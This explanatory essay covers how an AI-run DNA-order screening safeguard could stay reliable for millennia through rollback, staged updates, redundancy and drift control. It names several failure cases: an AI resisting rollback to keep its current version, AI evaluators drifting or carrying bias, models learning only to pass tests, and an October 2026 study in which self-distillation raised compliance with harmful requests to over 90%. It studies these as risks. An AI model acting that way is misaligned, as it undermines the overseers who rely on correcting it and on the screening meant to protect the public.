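The file listed the traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell automated visitors from people. A change to database permissions had filled it with duplicates, and the software that read it could not handle more than 200 entries in total. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, but Cloudflare was changing the database in stages, so for a while some rebuilds were good and others bad. The network kept recovering and failing, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also went down by coincidence, strengthening the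 suspicion.

The engineers rolled some services back to an earlier version of the main traffic software. This reduced the damage but did not end it, because the earlier version had the same problem with the file. The newer version crashed visibly when handling customers' traffic, while the older one kept running and gave every visitor a score of zero. A screening program that reacted to a bad file by scoring every order as harmless would be far more dangerous than one that stopped.

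Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last good file if it can't read a new one. If there is no good file, it lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on what engineers chose in advance for each product. For the file that caused the November outage, it would let traffic through, which makes sense for a company whose customers need their websites to stay up. The screening program should instead hold all orders until it works again. Delays would be expensive for biologists, and an attacker could cause them, but they would not be catastrophic. Holding orders doesn't protect against flaws that cause no visible failure, because nothing would trigger the hold.

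### How many versions to keep

To roll back, the safeguard needs a stored version from before the flaw. If monitors always find flaws before the next update, keeping two versions is enough, as *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) points out for computers that save their work. Otherwise, a flaw can survive several updates, and each newly stored version may replace an older, sound one.

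Suppose the safeguard stores the latest k versions and updates every t years. The last sound version disappears k − 1 updates after the flaw arrives. By the formula in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, the chance that nobody has found a visible flaw by then is at most

e^(−d(k − 1)t)

With d at 10 and an update every seven weeks, this comes to about 24% for two versions, 0.4% for five and 3 in a million for ten. Since the example safeguard would have only about seven flaws in 10,000 years, ten versions are plenty for the flaws its monitors can detect. A supercomputer that has lost its last good save can restart the calculation from the beginning, which wastes time, but the safeguard's first version could be thousands of years out of date.

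Storage is cheap, so designers may as well keep more versions, perhaps the latest ten and one from each earlier century. They then have to find a sound one. Any number of saved versions can contain the same fault, and *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes trying older and older ones until one works. Engineers who know what the flaw does can search faster. If a toxin gets past version 1,000 but not version 1, they test version 500 and keep halving the range, which takes about ten tests. This works if the flaw did not disappear and return in between.

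*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* suggests checking the state just before each save, which guarantees that the last save is good if the check misses nothing. An exact comparison comes close to missing nothing for updates that restore the system, but for an update that changes the system, the check is the same gate that let the flaw through.

Rolling back a long way also brings back old decay. In the example, a version from a century ago has a hazard of 1% per year, so running it for a week adds a risk of only about 0.02%. A version from a thousand years ago adds about 0.2% per week, a fifth of the risk budget. These figures assume that the old version still works with everything around it, which may not be true. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Aerobraking Extra Burn Anomaly (1997)* (1998) reports that in 1997 controllers installed new ground software a day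 early. It didn't match the software on the spacecraft, and the spacecraft repeated an engine burn that it should have made once. A rollback can cause the same kind of mismatch by returning one part to an old version while the others stay current.

Engineers could instead remove only the bad change and keep everything added since. But nobody has run that combination before, so it is a new change with its own chance of a flaw. It is safer to first roll back at once to a version with a track record and block any new toxins by hand, then prepare the corrected version without hurry.

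### Releasing in stages

In a *staged release*, an update goes first to a small part of the system and spreads only if nothing goes wrong there. In 2025, Cloudflare already released software this way, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and its system could reverse a release automatically. But its configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds, and such changes triggered both outages. CrowdStrike also staged its software releases but not its detection rule updates. Both companies have since extended staged release to these faster updates.

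Both companies moved quickly because they were trying to keep ahead of attackers. A safeguard also takes on risk by waiting, because most of the system keeps using the old version while an update runs on a small trial. In the example, each week of waiting adds about 0.019 to the accumulated hazard over 10,000 years, nearly twice the 1% allowance.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how quickly it reveals flaws. If monitors take five weeks on average to detect a flaw, a one-week trial catches only about 17% of visible flaws, and the chance of failure rises slightly, from 13.1% to 13.7%. If they take nine hours, a trial of a day and a half catches 98%. With a new version every day, overlapping trials and 1% of orders in each trial, the chance of failure falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%, which meets the target.

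That result is sensitive to flaws the monitors can't detect. Daily updates introduce about 365 flaws over the 10,000 years, and if one in a thousand were undetectable to the monitors, the same schedule would fail with a probability of about 31%. The designers would have to know that their monitors missed almost nothing before they could safely update so often.

A screening program can get most of an update's benefit while still testing it. During the trial, the old and new versions can both check every order, and an order ships only if both approve it. Any extra protection in the new version takes effect immediately. If the update has made the program overlook a toxin it used to catch, the old version still blocks the order. Engineers can also study each order on which the two versions disagree. The drawbacks are that more harmless orders are blocked, and that the trial will miss some flaws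 because no one happens to place an order that would reveal them.

### The part that updates may not touch

After the Mars upload, the spacecraft could no longer transmit information about what was wrong. Designers can guard against this by keeping the stored versions, and the mechanism that restores them, in a protected part that ordinary updates cannot change. This also stops an AI that has come to prefer its current version from blocking a rollback. Wu and colleagues protect their gate in the same way.

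Somebody still has to maintain that part. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that whatever carries out a modification must stay unmodified at least during the change. Perrier cites earlier research on machines that rewrite themselves, which found that the only options are an endless series of evaluators, each checking the one below it, or deciding to treat one part as fixed.

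Keeping a part fixed does not stop it from decaying. Suppose the protected part needs one update per century that changes it. If each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, a hundred updates use up the whole 1%, because nothing else can roll this part back. A flaw chance of 1 in 20,000 per update would keep the total within 1% with decay included, if the rest of the safeguard were perfect and the protected part's decay hazard grew 10,000 times more slowly than in the rest of the example.

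It may be possible to protect a very small part of the safeguard from updates that change how it works. This part would store versions, compare copies and restore them. These tasks have nothing to do with biology, so most of the part's decay would be wear, which can be repaired by updates that restore the original. The monitors need updates that change them, because they have to learn about new toxins. Designers can leave the monitors outside the protected part, so that a bad update to them might hide a flaw but could not destroy the mechanism for undoing the update.

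When the protected part itself has to change, two such parts could take turns updating each other. One stays unmodified during each change, which meets Perrier's condition and leaves a working mechanism if the update fails immediately. But if the part making the update already has a hidden flaw, it may pass that flaw to the other, so engineers should leave a long gap between the two updates and hold a full rollback drill before the second.

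## Keeping several copies: which errors they remove

Two protected parts that can repair each other are already a pair of copies. Designers can also copy the whole safeguard, so that if one copy fails, others keep working. Rollback helps only if somebody notices a flaw before it does harm, whereas a second working copy prevents the harm even if nobody notices the flaw. How much the extra copies help depends on whether they fail for separate reasons.

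### Voting and codes

Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a chance q of flipping between one check and the next. The safeguard keeps three copies, and each check resets all three to the majority value. It loses the bit only if at least two copies flip before the same check, which has a chance of about 3q². With five copies, at least three must flip, and the chance is about 10q³. If q is 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing the bit at each check is 3 in a million with three copies, 1 in 100 million with five, and 3.5 in 100 billion with seven. The chance of loss falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, while storage increases only in proportion.

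Suppose a safeguard has a terabyte of software and one stored bit in 100 billion flips each day, or about 80 bits a day in each copy. With three copies and a daily vote, the chance of losing any bit over 10,000 years is about 0.9%, which is nearly the whole risk budget. With five copies, the chance is about 3 in 10 trillion.

*Error-correcting codes* give similar protection with less storage. A simple one, the Hamming code, stores four bits of data with three check bits. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd number of ones. The groups overlap so that each of the seven stored bits affects a different combination of checks. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it. Storing three copies of the four bits would take twelve bits instead of seven. Longer codes do better still. Forethought notes that, by the noisy-channel theorem, a small constant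 factor of extra storage can make the chance of error arbitrarily low for long enough messages.

### Computing with unreliable parts

The safeguard also has to compute with its data, and the circuits that compute and vote make errors too. Suppose a voting circuit fails to output the majority value 1% of the time, and each of its three inputs is wrong 2% of the time. Its output is then wrong about 1.1% of the time. Better inputs can't bring that below 1%, because the last circuit is still unreliable. If the circuit errs more than one time in six, voting increases the error rate.

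In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann avoided relying on any single wire by replacing each one with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each logic component becomes N components working on separate wires from the bundles. After each operation, a further stage shuffles and combines the wires to push a mostly-on bundle closer to fully on and a mostly-off bundle closer to fully off.

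Von Neumann calculated how often such an operation malfunctions if each component errs once in 200 times. With 1,000 wires per bundle, the chance of a malfunction is about 3%. With 5,000 it is 4 in a million, and with 10,000 it is 1.6 in 10 billion. A machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He also calculated what a rough model of the human nervous system would need to go 10,000 years between serious errors. It would have to perform about two trillion times as many operations without an error, but its bundles would only need to be twice as large, about 28,000 wires.

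The bundles grow so slowly because the chance of error falls exponentially with their size. By the union bound, a computation of w steps fails with probability at most ε if each step fails with probability at most ε/w. This requires a number of copies proportional to the logarithm of w/ε, so for a fixed ε the whole computation takes about w log w operations. If each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate 250-fold, a computation a million times longer needs about five more copies in each bundle.

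*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits von Neumann with the argument for this logarithmic factor, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov with making it rigorous. Pippenger (1985) showed in *On Networks of Noisy Gates* that a constant factor is enough for "almost all" logical functions, in a certain sense. But some functions do need the logarithmic factor, including parity, the function that determines whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved this for parity after finding a questionable step in an earlier proof.

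Von Neumann's scheme also needs reliable components, and no bundle size works if each one errs more than about 1.07% of the time. Errors must also stay independent, which is why he shuffled the wires. If each wire's output fed back into the same wire, an error could circulate indefinitely, and the bundle would be no more reliable than N separate machines that never correct each other.

### How long a noisy system can last

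Peter Gács, a computer scientist at Boston University, studied the same problem in *cellular automata*, grids of identical simple machines that update their states based on their neighbours' states. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) states that n unreliable cells cannot preserve even one bit for longer than a time exponential in n.

If each cell has at least a chance ε of landing in any given state at every step, whatever happened before, then all n cells land in one particular pattern with a chance of at least ε^n per step. That erases everything the grid stored, so the information can't last much longer than (1/ε)^n steps. For ten cells and an ε of 1 in 1,000, that limit is 10^30 steps.

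Many correction rules fall far short of the limit. Suppose a grid stores a 0 by setting every cell to 0, and noise creates an island of ones. If each cell takes the majority value among itself and its four neighbours, a large rectangular island doesn't shrink. If the noise also produces ones more often than zeros, the island grows until it covers the grid.

Under a rule found by the mathematician Andrei Toom, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The cell at the north-eastern corner of an island of 1s has 0s on both of those sides, so it turns back to 0, which exposes the cells behind it. If there is no further noise, an island of width L disappears in about L steps. Gács, in *Reliably computing cellular automata*, reports a proof that under low noise, a finite grid keeps its information for a time that grows exponentially with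 the length of its side. The grid still loses the information eventually, but a designer can double its lifetime by lengthening the side by a fixed number of cells.

Such a grid preserves its data for an enormous time even though every cell sometimes errs, including while it is correcting others. The correction has to happen constantly and everywhere. Gács points out in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that running two large computers side by side and comparing them from time to time doesn't help, because both will very probably have made errors between comparisons.

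These results assume that faults change a cell's state but never its rule, whereas an update changes the rule. If the new rule is flawed, every cell will follow it, and voting will protect the flaw from noise. Gács faced a version of this problem in his constructions, in which blocks of cells cooperate to correct errors. Noise could damage the program that organized a block, so he built the program into each cell's rule, where noise could not reach it. The safeguard's protected part does the same job for its stored versions.

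### Backups for an endless future

The simplest use of copies is as backups. If each of N independent copies has a chance µ of disappearing each year, and the surviving copies replace any that are lost before the next year, the chance that all N disappear in the same year is µ^N. For any fixed N this yearly risk is constant, so over an endless future all the copies will eventually disappear at once. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked how fast the number of copies has to grow to prevent this.

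The yearly risks must add up to a finite total, as in a risk budget for an endless series of updates. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that it is enough for the number of copies to grow logarithmically. Here µ is the probability that a copy is lost in a given year, independently of the others. If the number of copies in year t is the logarithm of t to a base a between 1 and 1/µ, the risk in year t is t to a power below −1, so the total is finite. If a is 1/µ or more, the number of copies grows too slowly and the total is infinite.

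Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of disappearing per year. The safeguard keeps two copies in its first year, three until year 10, and four until year 100, adding another each time its age grows tenfold. It has six copies in year 10,000 and eleven in year one billion. The chance that it ever loses all of them is about 1 in 9,000.

Sandberg and Armstrong also considered copies that do not fail independently. If a fraction r of the copies always share the same fate, perhaps because they are in the same building, they count as one copy. The safeguard then needs about 1/(1 − r) times as many copies, and the number needed still grows logarithmically. But if some event could destroy every copy, and its probability never falls towards zero, no number of copies gives a chance of surviving forever. Sandberg and Armstrong expected such shared risks to dominate in practice, such as an error in the system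 that finds and replaces lost copies. Designers could run several of these systems and have another system repair them, but beyond some point the remaining shared risks would outweigh any benefit from expanding the scheme.

### Three copies of the safeguard

In the running example, a safeguard that updates at the best interval has a hazard h of about 1.4 in 10,000 per year. Suppose three copies screen every order and an order ships only if all three approve it, so a dangerous order gets through only if all three have failed. Suppose also that the copies fail independently, and that engineers notice and replace a failed copy in about five weeks, or τ = 0.1 years.

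One of the three fails at a rate of 3h per year. The chance that one of the other two fails before its replacement arrives is 2hτ. On average, the two failures then overlap for τ/2 years, so the chance that the last copy fails during the overlap is hτ/2. Multiplying these gives the rate at which all three are down at once:

3h × 2hτ × hτ/2 = 3h³τ²

This is about 8 in 100 trillion per year, or roughly 1 in a billion over 10,000 years. If an order needed only two approvals out of three, two failures would be enough to let a harmful one through, and the chance would be about 1 in 8,000. Letting any copy block an order is safer, but then a false alarm in any of the three holds up a harmless order.

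A *common-cause failure* disables several copies at once. In the widely used *beta-factor* model, a fixed share β of each copy's failures strikes all the copies together. If each copy has a hazard of h, these shared failures have a hazard of βh, however many copies there are.

| Copies | No shared failures | 0.1% shared | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
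| 2 | 0.004% | 0.15% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.14% | 1.4% | 13% |

If 1% of failures are shared, three copies have a 1.4% chance of failing together, about 17 million times the chance for independent copies. A fourth copy would make almost no difference. To meet the 1% target, the shared fraction would have to be below about 0.7%.

### What the copies have in common

It is fairly easy to keep copies from failing together for physical reasons. ACM Queue recommends auditing copies often and isolating them in different failure domains, so that no foreseeable disaster reaches all of them. The copies also need separate power supplies and chips of different ages, because chips from one batch tend to wear out at about the same time.

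Software errors are harder to remove this way, because copies usually run the same program. Half of the example safeguard's hazard comes from flawed updates. If all three copies install each update on the same day, they all receive its flaws, and the chance of failure over 10,000 years is at least 51%. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8 million Windows systems, which shows that adding copies helps little when they all receive the same flaw.

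The copies also share much of the decay, because a newly discovered toxin makes the list of dangerous sequences outdated in every copy. Only physical wear affects each copy separately, and updates that restore the system already deal with most of it. Identical copies therefore add the least protection against the risks that are hardest to remove by other means.

### Staggered updates

Designers can reduce the errors that copies share by updating one copy at a time. If they update the example safeguard's copies about 24 weeks apart, the last one receives an update about 11 months after the first. Until then, at least one copy still runs the old version and can block a toxin that the update makes the others miss, as in a trial that runs both versions together.

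If monitors take five weeks on average to find a visible flaw, only about 1 visible flaw in 12,000 would go unnoticed for 11 months. Invisible flaws would still spread to every copy. The safeguard introduces about 0.7 flaws in 10,000 years, so if 1% of them are invisible, the chance of an invisible flaw ever reaching all three copies is about 0.7%. That is far below 51%, but it uses most of the risk budget.

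Staggering updates only protects abilities that the old version had. If an update is meant to teach the program to recognize a newly discovered toxin but fails, the older copies won't recognize the toxin either. Staggering also gives little protection against someone who plants a flaw, since that person can wait until every copy has it before ordering the toxin.

### Independently built versions

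Another approach is to have separate teams write their own programs from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million random test cases.

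Six versions never failed, and all the others gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 130. By Knight and Leveson's counts, an average version failed on about 700 cases and an average pair failed together on about 13, when independent failures would have put the figure for a pair below one. A second version therefore removed most of the failures, but left many more than independence would predict.

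Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee (1985) had already explained how this can happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never communicate still tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose that 1% of orders are hard to classify, that each version gets 10% of those wrong, and that no version makes a mistake on the rest. Each version is then wrong on one order in 1,000. Two versions are both wrong on 10% of 10% of the hard orders, which is one order in 10,000. If their errors were independent across all orders, both would be wrong on only one in a million.

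The teams also share the specification. If it leaves out a class of toxins, every version will correctly implement the same mistake.

AI could write many versions with little effort, but they may be less varied than they look. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, models choosing among those options at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

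*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend, with models' mistakes becoming more similar as the models became more capable. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued. Test questions also differ from the rare orders that matter to a safeguard. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that three models from three companies are three independent checks.

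### Could copies keep an institution stable for millions of years?

Forethought claims that AI could keep a powerful institution's goals fixed for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The claim relies heavily on redundancy and assumes that people can align human-level AI with those goals.

Part of the argument is that error-correcting codes and voting among copies would remove small, random hardware errors from storage and computation. Events that damage many bits at once, such as earthquakes, are rare and usually noticeable, so an institution could store everything at many sites and replace any that were lost. On this account, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the information.

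Forethought accepts that digital error correction doesn't prevent changes in behaviour that arise from correct processing, as when an AI learns something that shifts its goals. It suggests that, for an important decision, an institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give each a different summary of the situation, and let them discuss it. The institution could also take a majority vote among AIs with slightly different backgrounds, which would remove changes that are effectively random. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that such methods could practically eliminate internal sources of drift.

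Critics reply that codes protect bits, and that a system can store and process every bit correctly and still behave badly in a changing world. They add that each layer of a computer system needs its own definition of an error. An error in stored bits is a difference from the other copies, and an error in a program might be a match with known malicious code, but there may be no agreed definition for a neural network that meets an unfamiliar input. Some critics also argue that correction must ultimately fail, because checking any component's effects takes more components, which need checking themselves, and harmful effects can spread before the checks are complete.

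The point about layers of checkers is correct, and Forethought concedes much of it. Error-correcting codes can't check changing updates, because there is no reference copy to compare them with. But the endless need for checkers doesn't by itself show that failure is inevitable. Toom's grid has no perfect checker, yet a large enough grid can keep its data for any stated period. That result covers random faults, not design mistakes, so it doesn't settle the question for AI behaviour. A safeguard also doesn't need to track every side effect of its components. The screening program only has to keep dangerous orders from shipping, and most side effects don't affect that.

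Some defenders of long-term stability suggest using many AI agents whose errors are only weakly correlated. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this could achieve. If each pair of agents has a correlation of ρ between their errors, averaging the judgments of N agents reduces the random variation about as much as averaging this many independent ones:

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

As the number of agents N grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and a million to hardly more. With a correlation of 0.01, a thousand are equivalent to about 90. Making the agents more different therefore soon helps more than adding more of them.

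Voting can also make a shared mistake more likely. If each agent independently has a 60% chance of misjudging a certain kind of order, a majority of a hundred agents will misjudge it about 97% of the time. A misleading argument that exploits a weakness they all share could also persuade nearly all of them. Forethought suggests that a cautious institution should respond to persistent disagreement by choosing an option that is clearly not catastrophic, which for the screening program would mean holding the order. But if none of the agents has learned to recognize a toxin, they will all approve the order, and no disagreement will trigger the hold.

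## Small changes that add up

Gates, rollback and spare copies help when a version is wrong, but a safeguard can also fail even if no single update is clearly wrong. Suppose each update to the screening program slightly changes how closely an order has to resemble a known toxin before the program blocks it. Reviewers compare each new version with the one before, find a difference too small to matter and approve it. After a few thousand updates, the program may be letting through orders that its designers would have blocked, and nobody can identify one update that caused the failure.

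This gradual movement away from the intended behaviour is *drift*. One kind is bio-creep in medical AI, in which each new model is a little less accurate than the last. Drift can also happen while every measured score improves. In Moser and colleagues' programs, the true score fell as the gate's score rose. Reviewers' standards can also shift, and then the safeguard drifts with their approval.

### A random walk, with and without correction

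Let 0 stand for the intended behaviour and 1 for the point at which the safeguard no longer does its job. Suppose each of the example's 7,000 updates moves the safeguard by 0.01, up or down with equal chance. No single update is a flaw, since each covers only 1% of the distance from 0 to 1.

Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical distance from the start (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 7,000 updates it is 0.01 × √7,000, or about 0.84. The safeguard then has about a 23% chance of being beyond the limit in either direction. The chance that it crossed the limit at some point is twice that, about 46%, because a walk that has just reached the limit is equally likely to finish on either side of it. The higher figure matters because later updates can't undo a catastrophe.

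Smaller steps make crossing much less likely in this model. The chance is 3.4% with steps of 0.005 and under 1% with steps of 0.0042.

Now suppose each update also removes 5% of whatever deviation has built up:

new deviation = 0.95 × old deviation + random step

The typical distance then stays near 0.01/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.03, however many updates there are. With steps of exactly 0.01, the deviation can't exceed 0.2, because at that distance the correction removes as much as a step can add. The correction can be slow. At 5% per update, halving a deviation takes about 14 updates, or 19 years.

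### What defeats the correction

A steady push in one direction is easy to overlook. Suppose each update also moves the program 0.001 towards leniency, perhaps because customers complain only about blocked orders. Without correction, the push alone carries the program to the limit in 1,000 updates, or about 1,400 years. Even a push of 0.00014 per update would reach the limit in 7,000 updates. Engineers would struggle to spot this smaller push in the records, because its total effect takes nearly 5,000 updates to match that of the random steps.

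With the 5% correction, a push of 0.001 does little harm. The deviation settles where the push and the correction balance, at 0.001/0.05, or 0.02. Holding the program at the limit would take a push of 0.05 per update, five times an ordinary step, which reviewers would probably notice. But if the correction removes only 0.1% of the deviation per update, a push of 0.001 is enough to hold the program there.

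Choosing between candidates can turn random changes into a steady drift in one direction. Suppose engineers prepare two candidates for every update, each with a random deviation of typical size 0.01, and the gate picks the more lenient one because it delays fewer harmless orders. The more lenient of the two deviates on average by 0.0056 towards leniency, so without correction the program reaches the limit after about 180 updates, or 250 years. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI systems that improve themselves, calls this *selection distortion* and suggests keeping the rejected candidates and comparing their risk with that of the accepted ones. In its example, one candidate acts harmfully in 10% of cases and another in 30%, so an evaluator that always picks the second raises the risk by ten percentage points over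 choosing at random.

The correction also fails if its reference version changes. The 5% rule pulls the safeguard towards a reference version, which engineers may periodically replace with the current version because the old one is out of date. Each replacement makes the accumulated deviation permanent.

| How often the current version becomes the reference | Typical distance from the original after 7,000 updates | Chance of having crossed the limit |
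|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.03 | Negligible |
| Every 100 updates (about 140 years) | 0.27 | Under 0.1% |
| Every 10 updates (about 14 years) | 0.68 | About 27% |
| Every update | 0.84 | 46% |

The reviewers at first compared each version only with its predecessor, which gives no protection against drift. Replacing the reference version about once a century does little harm, provided nothing consistently pushes the changes in one direction.

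Rare large jumps are a separate problem. If one update in 10,000 moves the safeguard by 1 or more, the chance of at least one such jump over 7,000 updates is 50%, and a correction that works over decades can't prevent it. Smaller jumps can be just as dangerous if the correction works only near the intended behaviour. For example, if a program stops reporting its own errors once it is 0.3 away from that behaviour, a jump of 0.3 may be as bad as a jump of 1.

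### Misalignment from a model's own safe answers

An experiment from October 2026 shows a push and a moving reference acting together. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang studied a way of training a language model on itself. A "teacher" model sees a prompt plus a cue, a short piece of extra text. A "student", the same model without the cue, learns to answer as the teacher would. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next step.

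The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the starting models, Qwen3 and Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters each, refused or answered safely. The cue was "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and neither made the starting models more willing to help with harmful requests. The researchers then tested the models on 440 other unsafe questions. Training on answers written with the cue "Excellent" in view raised the share of questions that the model complied with from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. When the student wrote the answers without seeing the cue, the share rose to between 47% and 57%. A control cue, "Do not help with my request", did not make the models less safe.

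When the starting model stayed the teacher throughout, compliance did not rise, and ordinary training on the same 20 safe answers slightly lowered it. The drift model may explain why. The cue gives a small push, and a student that follows a fixed teacher can move only as far as the cue takes that teacher. Once the student becomes the teacher, the next push starts from its new position, so the pushes add up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the change concentrated in the first few words of each answer. They suggest, similarly, that repeated training amplifies a small initial shift there, though they call this only a first hypothesis.

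Even simulated users who praised the model's refusals raised compliance, from 31% to as much as 55%. Others, who only said before each answer what kind of explanation they preferred, raised it to as much as 64%. The effect grew with model size, up to the largest model tested (32 billion parameters). Scores on school mathematics and on following instructions did not fall, so a general test of ability would have missed the change.

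The figures show the effect at its strongest, because for each run the researchers picked the stage of training at which the model was most harmful on a validation set while still giving fewer than 5% garbled answers. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the problem, so the researchers had to search for ones that did. When 15 of the 20 prompts were harmless, one of the four combinations of model and training method ended up safer than it began. The researchers tested only two model families.

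A screening model might well go through a similar loop, because experts who can label new orders are expensive and engineers might prefer to retrain the model on its own past decisions. Judging by this experiment, they should at least keep a frozen model as the teacher and test safety separately from general ability.

### Comparing with a frozen version

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of drift controls built around a fixed reference. A language model with eight billion parameters revised its answer to each of 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. The tasks were divided equally among programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. After each cycle, the system compared the new answer with the starting model's in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical distribution, and combined the four differences into a *Goal Drift Index*. Revision stopped if the index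 passed 0.44, a limit set after a trial on 18 tasks. It also stopped if an answer broke all the rules for its task, or if quality seemed likely to fall back.

The index averaged 0.335. Average quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in programming and from 0.69 to 0.81 in mathematics, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 in truthfulness. All 170 rule violations were in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were invented facts.

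It is hard to tell from these results whether the controls work, because Sahoo and colleagues never ran the system without them and only argue that it would probably have drifted more. Each cycle put feedback into a new prompt instead of retraining the model, so the drift is a change in answers to one task. The paper reports that the index trended upward by an average of 0.05 per cycle. At that rate the average would pass the limit within about two more cycles, but the charts show the index levelling off after three to five cycles. The share of tasks that settled down is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

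Measuring from the starting model was still the right choice, because it shows how small changes add up. But a safeguard is supposed to change, and an index like this one rises whether the program is learning about a new toxin or drifting from its purpose. As Sahoo and colleagues point out, the comparison also can't reveal a fault that the starting model already had.

Designers could limit the comparison to behaviour that should never change. The program should always hold an order when in doubt, obey a command to roll back and block every toxin on the original list. A frozen set of tests for these behaviours would be a reference that never needs replacing, but it would correct only the behaviour it covers. If the safeguard could drift in ten independent ways and the tests covered nine, the tenth would still have a 46% chance of crossing its limit.

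### Reviewers whose standard moves

Outside reviewers, human or AI, could check more than a fixed set of tests can, and they would not need to be very sensitive. Suppose they examine the safeguard once every 100 updates, notice only deviations of at least 0.5, and restore the original behaviour when they find one. A deviation they missed would have to grow by another 0.5 before the next review to cause a failure, which is five times the typical distance for 100 random steps. The chance of this happening at least once in 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000.

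That calculation assumes that the reviewers' idea of the intended behaviour stays fixed. Ten thousand years is about 400 human generations. If each generation's idea differs from the previous one's by 0.05 in a random direction, the typical total movement is 1.0, and the chance that the standard crosses the limit is about 60%. The safeguard would then cross the limit too, and no review would find anything wrong. A written standard would help, but reviewers in the final millennium would have to interpret a document about twice as old as writing is now.

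AI reviewers can drift much faster. Gong and colleagues use the term *evaluator drift* for changes in the criteria that people or systems use to judge updates. Some training methods already use a model's own judgments to guide its improvement. If engineers revise such an evaluator using outputs it approved earlier, each round may reinforce its blind spots. A fixed evaluator avoids this problem but can still be biased. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which AI judges favoured answers for their position or style, and a similar bias in a safeguard would steadily push its updates in one direction.

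Engineers can use two comparisons to tell whether a change in scores comes from the evaluator or the safeguard. If an old evaluator and a new one score the same saved versions under the same conditions, any difference is due to the evaluators. Having one fixed evaluator score successive versions shows how the safeguard has changed. But a fixed evaluator gradually becomes less useful, because nobody designed it to detect failures that appeared later. Overlapping evaluators, each tested against the one before, give some continuity. If each is compared only with its immediate predecessor, though, the reference point changes with every replacement, so each new evaluator should also score cases from the first one.

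Gong and colleagues would not let the update under review control the approval of a new evaluator, just as Wu and colleagues would not let it control their gate.

### An AI that helps to correct itself

The AI that runs the safeguard might supply the correction itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses *corrigible* in a broad sense, for an AI that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible.

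Christiano starts from the usual assumption that an AI prefers to build successors with its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of what its overseers want, the distortion persists, and it may grow if the successors also copy badly. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share the overseers' preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only approximately, it knows that the overseers would want the approximation to improve. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead to the same place, which Christiano calls a *basin of attraction*. He compares a series of AI systems that design one another to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on the balance beam that others picture. They stay on course unless they jump to a different part of the landscape.

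In the terms used here, Christiano expects the AI to provide the 5%. Corrigibility would also address Salib's worry about successors with different goals, since a corrigible AI does not try to preserve its own goals. Drift would then matter only if it were large enough to destroy corrigibility, so designers could ignore slight deviations and treat failures as separate events, much like flaws.

Christiano calls the argument simplified and not at all formal. He accepts that some small changes to a mind would end its corrigibility, so engineers would have to design systems in which such errors were unlikely. He also accepts that corrigibility learned through training can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't protect against that kind of failure.

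*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* develops this last point with an analogy. An engineer has to promise that a cargo ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but may test it only on a lake. The engineer can find and fix leaks and drag there. Once the tests stop finding problems, the ship may still be too weak for the storm, and only a good theory of storms and rust can help. For an AI, the storm corresponds to a time when it has learned a great deal, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. The AI can predict what will happen then only slightly better than its overseers can. Training away each visible problem may fix the cause or may only teach the AI to pass the test.

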